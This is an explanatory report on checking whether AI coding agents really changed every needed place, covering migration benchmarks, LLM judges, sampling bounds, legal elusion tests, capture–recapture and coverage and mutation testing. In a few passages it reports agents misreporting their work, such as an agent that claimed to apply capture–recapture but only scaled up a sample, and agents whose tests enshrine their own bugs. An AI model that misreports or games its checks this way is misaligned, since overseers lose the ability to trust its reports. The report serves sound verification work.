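Hong and colleagues also ran the behaviour checks on the 180 submissions that failed the audit, and 30 passed every check. Using the checks alone, the benchmark would have credited 118 runs with a perfect migration, but only 88 of them had passed the audit.

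Hong and colleagues say the 30 runs kept the behaviour by skipping the migration, which seems too strong for at least five of them. Those five rewrote cmark, a library that converts formatted text, from C into Rust and met seven of the task's eight criteria, including the removal of the C code. They failed because the Rust copied the C statement by statement, including its manual memory management, and so gained none of the safety that people move to Rust for. Whether such a rewrite counts as finished depends on how the request defines the expected change.

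A much larger group of 252 runs replaced the old technology but broke something and failed the behaviour checks. Of the 340 runs that passed the audit, 58% passed at least 99% of the behaviour checks, but only 26% passed all of them. Eighteen runs failed only one check. Four models that moved a web application from the Vue framework to React each failed only one of 21,769 checks, and it was the same one. The original site sends a visitor from `/` to `/#/`, but the new versions stay at `/`, which breaks existing bookmarks and shared links.

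In the third stage, a verifying agent could reject a submission only with a test that passed on the original and failed on the submission, and the failure had to recur three times. Five of the six agents each had an area to examine, and the sixth could look anywhere. They rejected 60 of the 88 submissions that reached them, and the median time to a counterexample was 17 minutes. In ChartMuseum, a server that stores software packages, the original and the migrated version sent an upload to different handlers if a request header had one extra space. In a port of a Go library to the language Zig, a timestamp with a comma before the fractions of a second became ordinary text.

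The benchmark accepted 28 runs because the verifiers did not defeat them, which is weaker evidence than a proof of equivalence. The result also depends on which verifiers are used. The two that used Claude Opus 5 defeated 55.7% and 53.4% of the submissions, while the other four defeated between 21.6% and 26.1%. Without those two, the benchmark would have accepted 46 runs. With stronger verifiers, it would probably accept fewer than 28.

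The benchmark's three stages suggest which evidence to collect for a ledger. A rename or migration needs both a check that the old form is gone and a check that the behaviour is unchanged, because neither check can replace the other. *When LLM-Generated Refactorings Ripple* (2026) makes a similar distinction for changes that restructure code, between evidence that a change broke callers and evidence that it altered behaviour. It warns against combining the two into one claim about how often the changes are wrong.

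### How often places are missed and how often edits are wrong

Two other benchmarks test changes that span many files or more than one repository. *SWE-Bench ProMax* (Shi, Xu and colleagues, 2026) contains 170 refactorings, changes that restructure code without altering its behaviour, from real projects in seven languages. The developers' own versions changed 11.5 source files on average, and one that reorganised NASA's flight software touched 244 files, including tests. *WideSWE* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) contains 120 bug fixes and new features that each require changes in at least two repositories. Each required repository has at least one hidden test that fails on the original code, so an agent can't succeed if it leaves any of these repositories unchanged.

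| | SWE-Bench ProMax | WideSWE |
|---|---|---|
| Best result | 41.2% of tasks (GPT-5.2) | 42.5% of tasks (GPT-5.6-sol) |
| Evidence of missed places | Agents edit fewer files than the original developers | In 28 of the best agent's 69 failures, at least one required repository had no substantive change |
| Evidence of wrong edits | Not counted separately | In 41 of the 69 failures, the agent had edited every required repository |

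The two success rates aren't comparable, since the tasks and models differ. SWE-Bench ProMax used an older generation of models.

Shi and colleagues compared the number of files changed by two of their models with the number changed by the original developers. For both models, 90% of attempts changed about 10 files or fewer, while 90% of the developers' versions changed about 20 or fewer. The researchers conclude that incomplete refactoring is the main cause of failure, and report that agents often edit the central files correctly but miss call sites, configuration, documentation and supporting test files. The conclusion is plausible, but a file count is a crude measure, because an agent can edit the right number of files but choose the wrong ones, or finish the job properly in fewer. Measuring recall, the share of required places that the agent changed, would take a list of those places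 for each task.

WideSWE comes closer to that at the level of repositories. Two researchers read the records of each failed run, agreed on 91.2% of the classifications and settled the rest by discussion. The best agent, GPT-5.6-sol in Codex, failed 69 times, 26 of them because it did not recognise a necessary change and two because it recognised the change but never made it. In one of the 26, the request covered the Go, Python and Ruby versions of the error-reporting library Sentry, but the agent decided it was about the Go version and left the other two unchanged.

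In 52% of its failures, Gemini 3.8 Flash identified the necessary work but didn't deliver it, often because it kept investigating and planning. The other six agents had edited every required repository in 59% to 73% of their failures.

These last figures overstate the share of wrong edits because they also include places missed inside an edited repository. In another Sentry task, the agent corrected two of the Python library's integrations and the Ruby code but overlooked the integration with Celery, a system for background jobs. Celery would be a missed place in a ledger with one row per integration, but WideSWE counts the run among those that failed after editing because the agent had edited both repositories. The number of failures with a missed place is therefore at least 28, the number with an unchanged repository.

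Some failures are clearly wrong edits. One task required a service to send structured information about an error to another service. The agent changed both services to use a plain string instead, and its own tests used strings too. The receiving service passed all 18 of the agent's local tests but only one of the six hidden tests. A checker who accepted the agent's tests as evidence would have marked both places as changed correctly.

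Wang and colleagues also tested whether a separate run for each repository would repair these failures. They used GPT-5.6-sol on 89 tasks whose instructions worked unchanged in both settings. In the joint runs, 73 repositories failed. Of the 20 that the agent had left unmodified, 12 (60%) passed when it worked on them alone. Of the 53 that it had modified, only 5 (9%) did. The two groups contain different tasks, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of a separate run precisely. It still suggests that the two kinds of unresolved row need different remedies. A missed place often needs only a fresh attempt at that place, while a wrong edit probably needs new information, such as a failing test or the correct specification.

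However, separate runs used about three times as many requests and completed fewer whole tasks (36.0% against 40.4%), partly because an agent confined to one repository couldn't consult the related code. An agent that goes back to a missed row should therefore still have access to the places already changed.

### When a model may judge a row

Judging 50 rows by hand is tedious and judging 5,000 is impractical, so a program should check whatever it can, such as the number of arguments in a call or whether an old name is still present. Ben Amor and colleagues do this for Python with tests that inspect the structure of the changed code. For Java, they add a tool that detects refactorings, to reject code that compiles but refactors nothing. A language model can judge some of the remaining rows, which need to be read.

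The audit in SWE Refactor Bench gives the most relevant error rates. Its judge, GPT-5.6-sol, answered each question three times, and the majority answer counted. It had to cite checkable evidence for every failing verdict. Two researchers from outside the project then classified 156 runs without seeing the judge's verdicts. The judge rejected 14 (16%) of the 89 migrations they considered genuine and accepted 2 (3%) of the 67 they considered not genuine. The researchers divided the tasks between them, so the comparison doesn't show how often two people would disagree.

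The same tendency to reject appears in *LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions* (2026), where a model judged whether reported security flaws matched known ones. It agreed with two human experts on 48 of 50 reports, and in both disagreements it rejected a match that the experts accepted. The researchers then checked every match the model accepted in the whole evaluation and found one mistake.

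If the audit's error rates held for the 40 edited calls in the billing program, the judge would raise about six false alarms among the 37 correct rows and have about a 9% chance of accepting at least one of the three wrong currencies. Both figures are rough, because the rates come from verdicts on whole migrations and the second figure assumes independent errors. A false alarm takes somebody a few minutes to check. A wrongly accepted row does more harm because nobody looks at it again, unless the checker also inspects a sample of the accepted rows.

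A model may reasonably judge a row when the question is narrow and the answer is visible in the material it receives, such as "Does this call pass the customer's currency field as its first argument?" Asking "Does this code meet the requirement?" is much riskier. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, asked five models that question about correct and faulty versions of over 700 small programs, without letting them run tests. The models often rejected correct code, and did so more often when the prompt also requested an explanation and a corrected version. Jin and Chen suggest running both the original code and the model's correction against tests to see whether the supposed fault is real. The models were older ones, such as GPT-4o, so current models may have lower error rates. *Evaluating Non-English Developer Support in Machine Learning for Software Engineering* (2026)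 tested models as judges of code comments and also found them more reliable on explicit errors visible in the text.

Uncertain verdicts should go to a person. *Just-in-Time Catching Test Generation at Meta* (2026) describes models judging whether failing tests pointed to real bugs or were false alarms. On 600 cases, their "false alarm" verdicts were right over 98% of the time, but only where the models' scores were at the extreme end of the scale. In the SWE Refactor Bench audit, the three answers to a question agreed 96.3% of the time, but 35 of the 340 passing runs had at least one question where one of the three answers was a rejection. Split votes are an easy way to pick out rows for a person to read.

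Some rows shouldn't be left to a model, however confident its answer. A model that sees only the code can't determine which currency a customer pays in, so the checker has to supply the account data or run a test. A model also shouldn't decide that a place may deliberately be left unchanged, because that changes what the developer agreed to. Ambiguous rows can also make up much of the work. *How is Google using AI for internal code migrations?* (2025) reports that people remained heavily involved in choosing which places to migrate because so many were ambiguous, even though a model helped by predicting whether each file still needed migrating.

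## What a sample says about the places nobody checked

Some changes touch too many places to check them all. Google's ID migrations involved 93,574 edits. At three minutes each, one person would need about 4,700 hours to read them all, but only 15 hours to read 300 chosen at random. If those 300 are all correct, the checker can put an upper limit on the share of all the edits that are wrong, but can't say that every edit is right.

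### What a clean sample of 300 shows

Call a place bad if the agent missed it or changed it wrongly, and let p be the share of bad places in the domain. A random place is good with probability 1 − p. If the domain is much larger than the sample, n random places are all good with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of catching at least one bad place is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If 1% of the places are bad, a sample of 100 catches at least one 63% of the time, and a sample of 300 does so 95% of the time.

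The same formula gives an upper bound on p, the share of bad places, when a sample of n places turns up none. The bound is the value of p at which a clean sample would occur only 5% of the time. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is roughly 3/n when p is small, because ln(0.05) is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is about −p. Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three. If 300 sampled places are all clean, the 95% upper bound is 1%, which still allows about 100 bad places among 10,000.

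The 95% describes the method, which would produce a clean sample less than one time in twenty if 1% or more of the places were bad. It isn't the probability that this change is nearly right, which also depends on how reliable the agent usually is.

The formula doesn't require the agent's mistakes to be independent, because the randomness comes from the draw. But the checker has to draw places individually. Suppose the checker instead draws 30 files and reads ten places in each, and the mistakes fill 1% of the files and appear nowhere else. Checking those 300 places finds a mistake only 26% of the time, the same as checking 30 places drawn individually. The checker also has to choose the places with a random-number generator. The formula gives no valid bound for the first 300 search results, or for 300 places that an agent picked as representative, since an agent that overlooked one kind of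 call will probably leave it out of its selection too.

The bound also assumes that the checker recognises every bad place in the sample. In OverclaimBench, agents that touched every file still missed about a third of the planted defects. If a checker recognises only two-thirds of bad places, finding none in a sample of 300 gives a bound of about 1.5% instead of 1%, or 150 places in 10,000.

### When only a few places are bad

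A small sample will probably miss errors that occur in only a few places. Suppose five of 2,000 files are bad and the checker reads 900 at random, leaving 1,100 unread. The chance of missing the first bad file is 1,100/2,000. If it is missed, the chance of missing the second is 1,099/1,999, and so on. The five fractions multiply to about 0.05, so the checker has to read about 900 files for a 95% chance of finding even one of the five. If only one file is bad, the checker has to read 1,900 for the same chance.

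| Bad places in the domain | Places to check out of 2,000 | Places to check out of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 60 | 290 |
| 10 | 520 | 2,600 |
| 5 | 900 | 4,500 |
| 1 | 1,900 | 9,500 |

The counts are rounded, and each gives about a 95% chance of finding at least one bad place. Finding one is enough to refute a claim of "all", but the developer wants all of them fixed. On average, the 900 files include only two or three of the five bad ones, and the chance that they include all five is under 2%.

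Choosing places more cleverly can't avoid this work. In *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation*, Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026) study searches that pass some items on for review and exclude the rest. They prove that ruling out m missed items among N₀ excluded ones takes a number of checks proportional to N₀/m, even if the checker chooses each item based on earlier results. Cutting the allowed misses from 100 to 10 therefore takes roughly ten times as many checks, as the table shows.

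### Sampling what the search did not return

A random sample of ten of the agent's 40 edited calls to `send_invoice` has a 59% chance of including at least one of the three with a wrong, hard-coded currency. But even reading all 40 can't reveal the ten calls that the agent never touched. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari prove that the same limit applies to any search. A checker who reads only the returned items sees the same evidence whether all of the excluded items are relevant or none are, so any bound based on that evidence must allow for every excluded item being relevant.

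Lawyers have the same problem when they search a company's files for documents they must hand to the other side. The null set is the documents that the search didn't return or that reviewers judged irrelevant. An elusion test draws a random sample from the null set, and the share of relevant documents in it estimates the elusion rate. In *City of Rockford et al. v. Mallinckrodt ARD Inc. et al* (2018), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois ordered such a test after a keyword search. The company objected to the cost but gave no evidence of it. The judge accepted a 95% confidence level with a 2% margin of error and wrote that disclosure had to be reasonable, not perfect, which is a lower standard than a developer who asks for all callers usually wants.

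According to *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021), a sample of 2,399 documents is enough for 95% confidence and a 2% margin of error, and the field became oddly fixated on that number. A 2% margin is loose for this purpose, since 2% of a null set (the documents left unreviewed) of 600,000 is 12,000 documents. If the sample contains no relevant documents, the rule of three gives a much tighter upper bound of about 0.125%, or 750 documents.

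A low elusion rate can also go with poor recall. In *Deal Genius, LLC v. O2COOL, LLC*, a 2023 order published by FindLaw, a special master (a court-appointed expert on document disputes) reviewed an elusion test in a patent case. Deal Genius had produced 54 documents in that round, then sampled 2,397 from the null set and found two more that were relevant, an elusion rate of 0.08%. The special master applied that rate to the null set of 662,502 and estimated that about 530 relevant documents had been missed. By that estimate, and counting only that round, Deal Genius had found roughly 9% of the relevant documents. With only two hits in the sample, the number missed could be up to about 1,700 at 95% confidence.

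O2COOL then proposed one more search, which returned 28 documents, all relevant. None had been in the sample, and the special master took this as a reason to doubt the test. That inference is weak, because the sample covered less than half a percent of the null set and would miss any given 28 documents about 90% of the time. The 28 are consistent with an estimate of 530.

The callers of `send_invoice` are rare in the same way. Suppose the billing program contains 10,000 call expressions, and text search and reference lookup together found 45 that call `send_invoice`. Five of the other 9,955 are missed callers. A random sample of 300 would include at least one of them only 14% of the time. If it included none, the 1% upper bound would still allow for about 100 missed callers, more than twice the number found. Recall could then be as low as 45/145, or 31%. An elusion test is more useful when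 many of the places in the domain need the change, as in a migration that touches most files.

The found places need sampling as well. ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution*, from an association of e-discovery specialists, warns that an elusion sample alone can overestimate recall, and recommends also sampling the documents that reviewers have already sorted. The court's order in *In re Broiler Chicken Antitrust Litig* (2018) shows how to do this after a software-assisted review:

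1. Draw 500 documents from those that reviewers judged relevant, 500 from those they rejected and 2,000 from those nobody reviewed.
2. Mix them and have an expert judge each one without knowing which group it came from.
3. Multiply each group's share of relevant documents by the size of the group.
4. Divide the estimated number of relevant documents found by the estimated total.

Suppose an agent considers a migration with 10,000 possible places. It changes 1,000, rejects 2,000 and never opens the other 7,000. A blind check of samples finds that 95 of 100 changes were needed, and that 2 of 100 rejected places and 3 of 300 unopened places should have been changed. That gives estimates of 950 needed changes made, 40 wrongly rejected and 70 never considered, so recall is about 950/1,060, or 90%. The 70 is the least certain estimate and could be as high as 180 at 95% confidence. The order in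 the chicken case treats a recall of 70% to 80% as consistent with an adequate review, but also requires the parties to consider how important the missed documents are. Importance matters in a migration too, because one missed call in the monthly billing run matters more than ten in abandoned scripts.

### Sampling again after a fix

If a sample finds a bad place, the natural response is to fix it, look for others like it and draw a new sample. The old sample can't support a bound on the repaired work, because the repairs were based on it. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari therefore require checking fresh places after each round of repairs.

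Even fresh samples are misleading if the checker keeps drawing them until one comes out clean. *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews* (2021) describes an "accept on zero" rule, under which lawyers resume the review whenever a sample contains a relevant document. Repeating the test biases it, because the process is more likely to stop when chance has produced an unusually good sample. If 1% of the places are bad and an agent draws ten separate samples of 300, it has about a 40% chance of getting at least one clean sample without fixing anything.

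One remedy is to decide the number of rounds in advance and divide the 5% error between them. With two planned rounds, each sample needs 97.5% confidence, and a bound of 1% takes about 370 clean places instead of 300. A report should also disclose every sample drawn, including the ones that found problems.

### Estimating misses from the overlap of two lists

Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking some, releasing them and counting how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. The method, called capture–recapture or the Lincoln–Petersen estimate, also works on two search results. If the searches find places independently, the first should find the same share of the second list as it finds of the whole domain. The estimated size of the domain is therefore

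(first count × second count) / overlap

*Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research*, a review by Ahrefors, Thelin and colleagues (2004), dates the use of capture-recapture in software inspection to 1992. Several people read the same code or design document and list the faults they find, and the method uses the overlap between their lists to estimate how many faults nobody found. Most of the evaluations in the review recommended a model that allows for some faults being easier to find than others, but Ahrefors and colleagues concluded that the field needed more experience using the method in practice.

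In the billing program, a text search that included ignored files found 41 calls, a reference lookup found 44, and 40 appeared on both lists. The estimated total is 41 × 44 / 40, or 45.1. The two lists together contain 45 calls and miss five, although the estimate implies that they miss almost none.

The estimate fails because both searches miss the same kinds of call, those made through dispatch tables and run-time names. The text search found 40 of the lookup's 44 calls, which suggests a recall of 91%, but it found only 41 of all 50 calls, a recall of 82%. Independent searches that found 41 and 44 of the 50 calls would share about 36, and the extra overlap makes both lists look more complete than they are.

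Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, also report that the method underestimates the remaining faults, because software development doesn't fully meet its assumptions. They propose correcting the result with a factor based on past experience. *Quantitative evaluation of capture-recapture models to control software inspections* finds that with fewer than four inspectors, no model is accurate enough and the underestimation is substantial. Two searches are too few by this standard, and adding two more of the same kind wouldn't help find calls that this kind of search can't detect.

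An overlap estimate is still useful as a warning, because little overlap between searches is evidence of many misses. *Multi-Agent Screening* (Chang and Zhang, 2026) proves that if searches tend to find the same items, the estimate gives a minimum for the number missed. In the paper's invented example, three AI reviewers recommend 200 of 1,000 papers, and human experts accept 120 of those. Among the papers that the third reviewer didn't recommend, each of the first two found 30 acceptable papers that the other missed, and both found another 6. At least 30 × 30 / 6, or 150, acceptable papers were therefore missed, so recall is at most 120 of 270, or 44%. For the billing program, the same calculation gives a minimum of 1 × 4 / 40, or 0.1 missed calls. That minimum is correct but doesn't help the checker, because a large overlap is not evidence that few calls were missed.

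The warning can mislead if the searches were meant to cover different places. A search of only Python files and a search of only configuration files will have almost no findings in common, even if both are complete. Chang and Zhang recommend applying the bound within each specialism, where the assumption holds.

A search that fails in a different way gives a better estimate. Suppose a week's log of the running billing program records 20 call sites, of which 18 are on the merged list of 45. The estimated total becomes 45 × 20 / 18, or 50. These numbers are invented, and a log can miss code that seldom runs. But the two calls missing from the list show that it is incomplete, even if the estimate is wrong. *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* (2026) gives some evidence for mixing methods. Nine versions of a literature screening, some by people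 and some by language models, together retained 316 eligible records. Seven of these appeared in only one version, and people had found all seven. The study can't count the records that all its selection methods missed, so it doesn't give the recall of either people or models.

An agent may also claim to have made such an estimate when it hasn't. *Apodex Discovery* (2026) describes an agent that was told to use capture–recapture to estimate how many unique documents several sources held. The agent named the method but simply scaled up a small sample, although it had already downloaded the fingerprints (short codes that identify identical content) it needed to measure the overlap. A checker should ask for all three counts.

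### Checking the riskiest places first

When bad places are rare and someone has a good idea of where they are, checking the likely spots first finds more of them than a random sample does. In the patent case, one well-chosen search found 28 relevant documents, while a random sample of 2,397 found two. Suppose 200 of the 10,000 call expressions in the billing program look up the function in a table or by a computed name, including the five that both searches missed. Reading those 200 would find all five missing callers, whereas a random sample would need about 4,500 expressions for a 95% chance of finding at least one.

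But finding nothing among the riskiest places gives no bound on the rest. Somebody chose those places based on an idea of what can go wrong, and that idea may have the same gap as the original search. The checker can look for the likeliest misses and still get a bound by reading every risky place and drawing a separate random sample from the others. If a sample of 300 from the remaining 9,755 expressions is clean, the bound for that group is still about 1%, or just under 100 calls. Reading the 200 risky ones catches any misses among them but hardly changes the bound.

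If there are too many risky places to read them all, the checker can sample them at a higher rate, for example half of the risky ones and 3% of the others. This still gives a valid estimate for the whole domain as long as the checker chooses at random within each group and weights the results by group size, as the court did in the chicken case. The report should give the size of each group, the number checked and the number found bad, because a single combined rate wouldn't show how few of the ordinary places the checker read.

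## What coverage and mutation testing say about "all edge cases"

Checking a sample of places can put an upper limit on how many callers an agent may have missed, but "all edge cases handled" is a claim about inputs. An agent usually supports it with tests, and sometimes with a coverage report, which shows how much of the code those tests ran. Tests can run all of the code and still leave out an input that breaks it.

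### Three ways to count coverage

Suppose an agent adds a late fee to the billing program. The fee is 2% of the invoice, capped at 50, if payment is more than 30 days late. Exempt customers pay no fee.

```python
def late_fee(amount, days_late, exempt):
    fee = 0
    if days_late > 30 and not exempt:
        fee = amount * 0.02
    if fee > 50:
        fee = 50
    return fee
```

Statement coverage is the share of executable statements that the tests run, and this function has six such statements. Branch coverage is the share of decision outcomes that the tests produce. The function has four outcomes, because each of its two `if` statements can be true or false. Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) also covers the conditions inside each decision, which are the true-or-false parts joined by `and` and `or`. For each condition, the tests must include two cases between which that condition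 and the decision's outcome change while the decision's other conditions stay the same. The function has three conditions: lateness, exemption and the cap.

| Tests so far | Expected fee in the newest test | Statements | Branches | Conditions (MC/DC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An invoice of 5,000, 45 days late, not exempt | 50 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 4 | 0 of 3 |
| Add the same invoice, 10 days late | 0 | 6 of 6 | 4 of 4 | 2 of 3 |
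| Add the same invoice, 45 days late, exempt | 0 | 6 of 6 | 4 of 4 | 3 of 3 |

MC/DC needs at least n + 1 tests for a decision with n conditions, while testing every combination needs 2ⁿ. For ten conditions, that is at least 11 tests instead of 1,024.

All three tests pass and every coverage measure is 100%, but no test checks the 2% rate. The first invoice is so large that the cap applies, so the function would still return 50 if the rate were 3%. Also, no test uses a payment exactly 30 days late.

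A coverage report is most useful when it shows a gap. A line that no test ran disproves the claim that everything is tested, and the report gives its location. Some gaps matter more than others. *On the Effectiveness of Snapshot Testing* (2026) describes a tool at Google that directs developers to untested code that resembles well-tested code or runs often in the live system.

Full coverage shows only that the tests ran each line or took each branch. *Evaluating the effectiveness of class-level LLM-generated test suites in Python* (2026) points out that tests can reach 100% line coverage without any meaningful assertions (checks that compare a result with the expected one). Even a test with assertions can miss a bug in code it fully covers. For example, a test that invoices a customer in dollars covers a call with a hard-coded `"USD"` but doesn't reveal that the call is wrong for other currencies.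 Projects can also exclude files or lines from the count, so a checker should confirm that the percentage includes the code the agent changed.

### Code that nobody wrote

Another function in the billing program divides a total equally among n people:

```python
def share(total, n):
    return total / n
```

A single test that checks that `share(10, 2)` returns 5 achieves full coverage, because the function has only one statement and no decisions. But `share(10, 0)` fails with a division error. The function needs a check for zero, and the coverage report doesn't reveal this because it only measures code that exists.

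Suppose the agent had handled the case by adding `if n == 0: return 0` before the division, but had not tested it. The same test would now run two of three statements and take one of two branches. An agent that handles an edge case without testing it scores lower on these measures than one that misses the case.

Strong models make such omissions too. In *Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code*, Haeri and Ghelichi (2026) asked Claude Opus 4.8 for a function that turns a range such as "3-6" into a list of numbers. Its function handled single numbers and rejected reversed ranges, but crashed with an obscure conversion error on "1-2-3", "-3-5" and an empty string. Three tests, on "7", "3-6" and "5-1", would run every line of that function without triggering any of these crashes.

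### Planting faults to test the tests

Mutation testing asks whether the tests would notice if the code were wrong. It has four steps:

1. A tool applies mutation operators, which are rules for small changes such as replacing `>` with `>=` or removing a function call. Each changed copy of the program is a mutant.
2. The tool runs the tests on each mutant. If any test fails, the tests have killed the mutant. Otherwise it survives.
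3. Someone examines the survivors. Some reveal gaps in the tests, and others are equivalent mutants, which behave exactly like the original on every input.
4. The mutation score is the number of killed mutants divided by the number of mutants that are not equivalent.

Here are ten mutants of `late_fee`, run against the three tests above:

| Original code | Mutant | Result |
|---|---|---|
| `fee = 0` | `fee = 1` | Killed |
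| `days_late > 30` | `days_late >= 30` | Survives |
| `days_late > 30` | `days_late < 30` | Killed |
| `and` | `or` | Killed |
| `not exempt` | `exempt` | Killed |
| `amount * 0.02` | `amount / 0.02` | Survives |
| `fee > 50` | `fee >= 50` | Survives (equivalent) |
| `fee > 50` | `fee < 50` | Killed |
| `fee = 50` | `fee = 51` | Killed |
| `return fee` | `return None` | Killed |

The tests kill seven mutants. The change to `fee >= 50` is equivalent to the original code, because it only replaces a fee of 50 with 50, so it is left out of the score. The score is therefore 7/9, or 78%, even though the tests have full coverage by all three measures. The other two survivors show which tests are missing. A payment exactly 30 days late kills one, and an ordinary invoice of 1,000, with a fee of 20, kills the other. Adding those two tests raises the score to 9/9.

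Equivalent mutants make the mutation score harder to interpret. No program can identify them in every case, and *Large Language Models for Multi-Lingual Equivalent Mutant Detection* (2026) notes that even good tests can't reach 100% unless these mutants are filtered out. But an agent that wrongly labels a surviving mutant as equivalent raises its own score, so a checker should read those labels and the reasons for them.

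Mutation testing is also slow, since each mutant needs its own test run. Apache POI, a Java library for Microsoft documents, yielded 27,565 mutants in one study. If its full test suite took a minute, running it on every mutant would take 19 days. A checker can cut this time sharply by mutating only the lines that the agent changed and running only the tests that reach them.

Even a perfect mutation score doesn't reveal omissions. The one test of `share` kills the mutants `total * n`, `total + n` and `total - n`, but a tool can't mutate a missing check for zero. The improved tests of `late_fee` kill every non-equivalent mutant in the table, yet the function returns a fee of −20 for an overdue credit note of −1,000, and nobody has said whether that is right.

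### Does high coverage mean that tests find faults?

Researchers had long found that tests with higher coverage detect more faults, but mostly in small programs, and some studies didn't control for the number of tests. Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014), in *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, studied five Java programs of 80,000 to 724,000 lines. They drew 1,000 random suites of each size (3, 10, 30, 100 or more tests) from each program's own tests, 31,000 suites in total, and measured each suite's coverage and the share of mutants it killed.

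Across suites of all sizes, coverage and the share of mutants killed rose together, with rank correlations between 0.79 and 0.95 (1 would mean both measures ranked the suites identically). But larger suites tend to do better on both. When the researchers compared suites of equal size, the correlation always fell. For Joda Time, a date library, it fell from at least 0.80 to essentially zero. For Apache POI, it fell from 0.94 to between 0.46 and 0.85, which is still informative. Inozemtseva and Holmes concluded that coverage helps find poorly tested code but makes a bad target.

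Readers often go too far in taking the study to show that coverage is useless. The lowest correlations come from a score that counts only mutants on lines the tests ran, which excludes the main benefit of coverage, reaching the line at all. The researchers also treated every mutant that a program's full test suite missed as equivalent, up to 35% of the mutants in one program, so the study provides no evidence about faults that the developers' own tests could not catch. Its strictest coverage measure required every combination of conditions, so the results apply only indirectly to MC/DC, which the aviation standard DO-178B requires for the most critical aircraft software.

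Other studies are closer to the situation of a developer, who usually has one suite to judge rather than a thousand to compare. *Code coverage for suite evaluation by developers* (2014) found that, across many open-source projects, statement coverage predicted the share of mutants killed better than branch or path coverage did. Results for real bugs are less consistent. *On the Effectiveness of Snapshot Testing* summarises work by Kochhar and colleagues, who found a moderate correlation between coverage and effectiveness in one large system and a strong one in another, but no significant correlation across projects between coverage and the number of bugs after release. *Assessing Exception Handling Testing Practices in Open-Source Libraries* (2021) cites a recommendation that developers strengthen what their tests check as well as raise coverage.

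The results differ for tests written by language models. In *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate with Effectiveness*, Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026) had 11 models write 101,123 tests for 318 Java methods, each with a known bug and a known fix. When the models worked from the fixed code, those whose tests had higher average branch coverage also detected more of the original bugs, with a correlation of 0.86 across 13 model settings. Within a single model's tests, the correlation was typically below 0.2. When the models worked from the buggy code, coverage was a poor predictor of bug detection in every comparison. The number of tests mattered much less than in the 2014 study.

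A developer checking an agent's work usually has tests written by one model for code that may be wrong, and coverage was least informative under those conditions. Mutation testing doesn't help either, because it starts from tests that pass on the current code, and a test that exposes an existing bug fails.

### Mutation testing at Meta

The best evidence for mutation testing in practice comes from Meta. *Mutation-Guided LLM-based Test Generation at Meta* (Foster, Harper et al., 2025) describes a system that starts from a written concern, such as a past privacy bug. One LLM agent adds a similar fault to a piece of code. If the existing tests still pass, a second agent judges whether the faulty version, called a mutant, behaves the same as the original. If it doesn't, a third agent writes a test that passes on the original and fails on the mutant.

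The system produced 571 new tests, and nearly half of them (277) added no line coverage. A tool that kept only tests with new coverage would have discarded those 277, although each caught a planted fault that no existing test caught. In trials, engineers accepted 73% of the tests they reviewed but judged only 36% relevant to privacy. When the equivalence judge was used alone, about a fifth of the mutants it called equivalent were not, and it missed more than half of the truly equivalent ones. Simple preprocessing raised its precision to 0.95 and its recall to 0.96.

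Tests written to kill surviving mutants pass on the current code by design, so they protect against future mistakes but can't show that the code is already wrong. An agent that writes them may even preserve its own bug. If the code charges a 2% late fee that should be 3%, a test that expects a fee of 20 on an invoice of 1,000 kills a mutant but treats the wrong rate as correct.

Meta also generates tests that are meant to fail. *Just-in-Time Catching Test Generation at Meta* describes a system that infers what a proposed change is for, lists ways it could go wrong and writes tests for those risks. It keeps the tests that pass on the old code and fail on the new. The researchers took 41 such failures to engineers, who confirmed eight as bugs, four of them severe. Engineers needed only a few minutes to dismiss a failure caused by an intended change. The method needs an earlier version that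 behaved correctly, so it can't find a missing zero check in a new function like `share`.

### When one agent writes the code and the tests

An agent that doesn't think of n = 0 while writing `share` is unlikely to think of it while testing. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) describes two ways an agent's own tests can mislead. If the agent misunderstands the request, its code and tests can agree and both be wrong. If it understands the request but tests only the behaviour it had in mind, the rest may work but is untested, and a later change can break it unnoticed.

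Zhao and colleagues give an example of a test that expects a bug's wrong result. A Java method should treat two pieces of text as equal if their characters match, even if the program stores them as different types. The buggy version returned false for "abc" stored as two different types. A model that saw this version wrote a test asserting that the two were not equal. The same model asserted that they were equal when it was given the correct version.

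Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) measured the effect in *On the risk of coding before testing*. They collected faulty programs that five models had written for short Python tasks and kept the hardest-to-detect fault for each task. Each model then wrote tests either in the conversation where the faulty code appeared or in a new one with only the task description. Tests written after the code detected 14% of the faults, while tests written from the description alone detected 25%.

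Average line coverage was between 95% and 99% whether or not the model could see the code, so a coverage report would have shown no difference. With one prompting method, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote almost twice as many tests when it could see the code, but they detected fewer faults than the tests written from the description alone. Writing tests without seeing the code is therefore worthwhile, but even those tests missed three-quarters of these deliberately difficult faults.

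Haeri and Ghelichi's experiment shows that the test writer also needs the rules the code should follow. Their test writer worked out expected results without using the code. When it planned its tests from only a short request, it caught 2 of 30 bugs. Given a paragraph stating the rules, it caught 27, and with one test for each rule it caught all 30. Doubling the number of tests without the rules barely helped. The researchers chose requests that hid edge cases, so the gap would be smaller for ordinary tasks, and on algorithmic tasks the rules made no difference. But in six further tasks, with rules from published standards, tests based on the rules caught every bug and the others caught 32%.

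Other results vary widely. *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026) found that model-written tests detected at most about 30% of faults in model-written code, even when the model was given a specification and inputs that triggered the faults. In *LLM vs. Human Unit Tests* (2026), tests by a model given relevant project context detected 69% of 29 real Python bugs, against 17.2% for the projects' existing tests. This comparison probably favours the model, because a bug that reached a project's history had often already passed its tests. Haeri and Ghelichi may have found a much higher detection rate because their bugs were mostly missing checks that were stated almost directly in a written rule.

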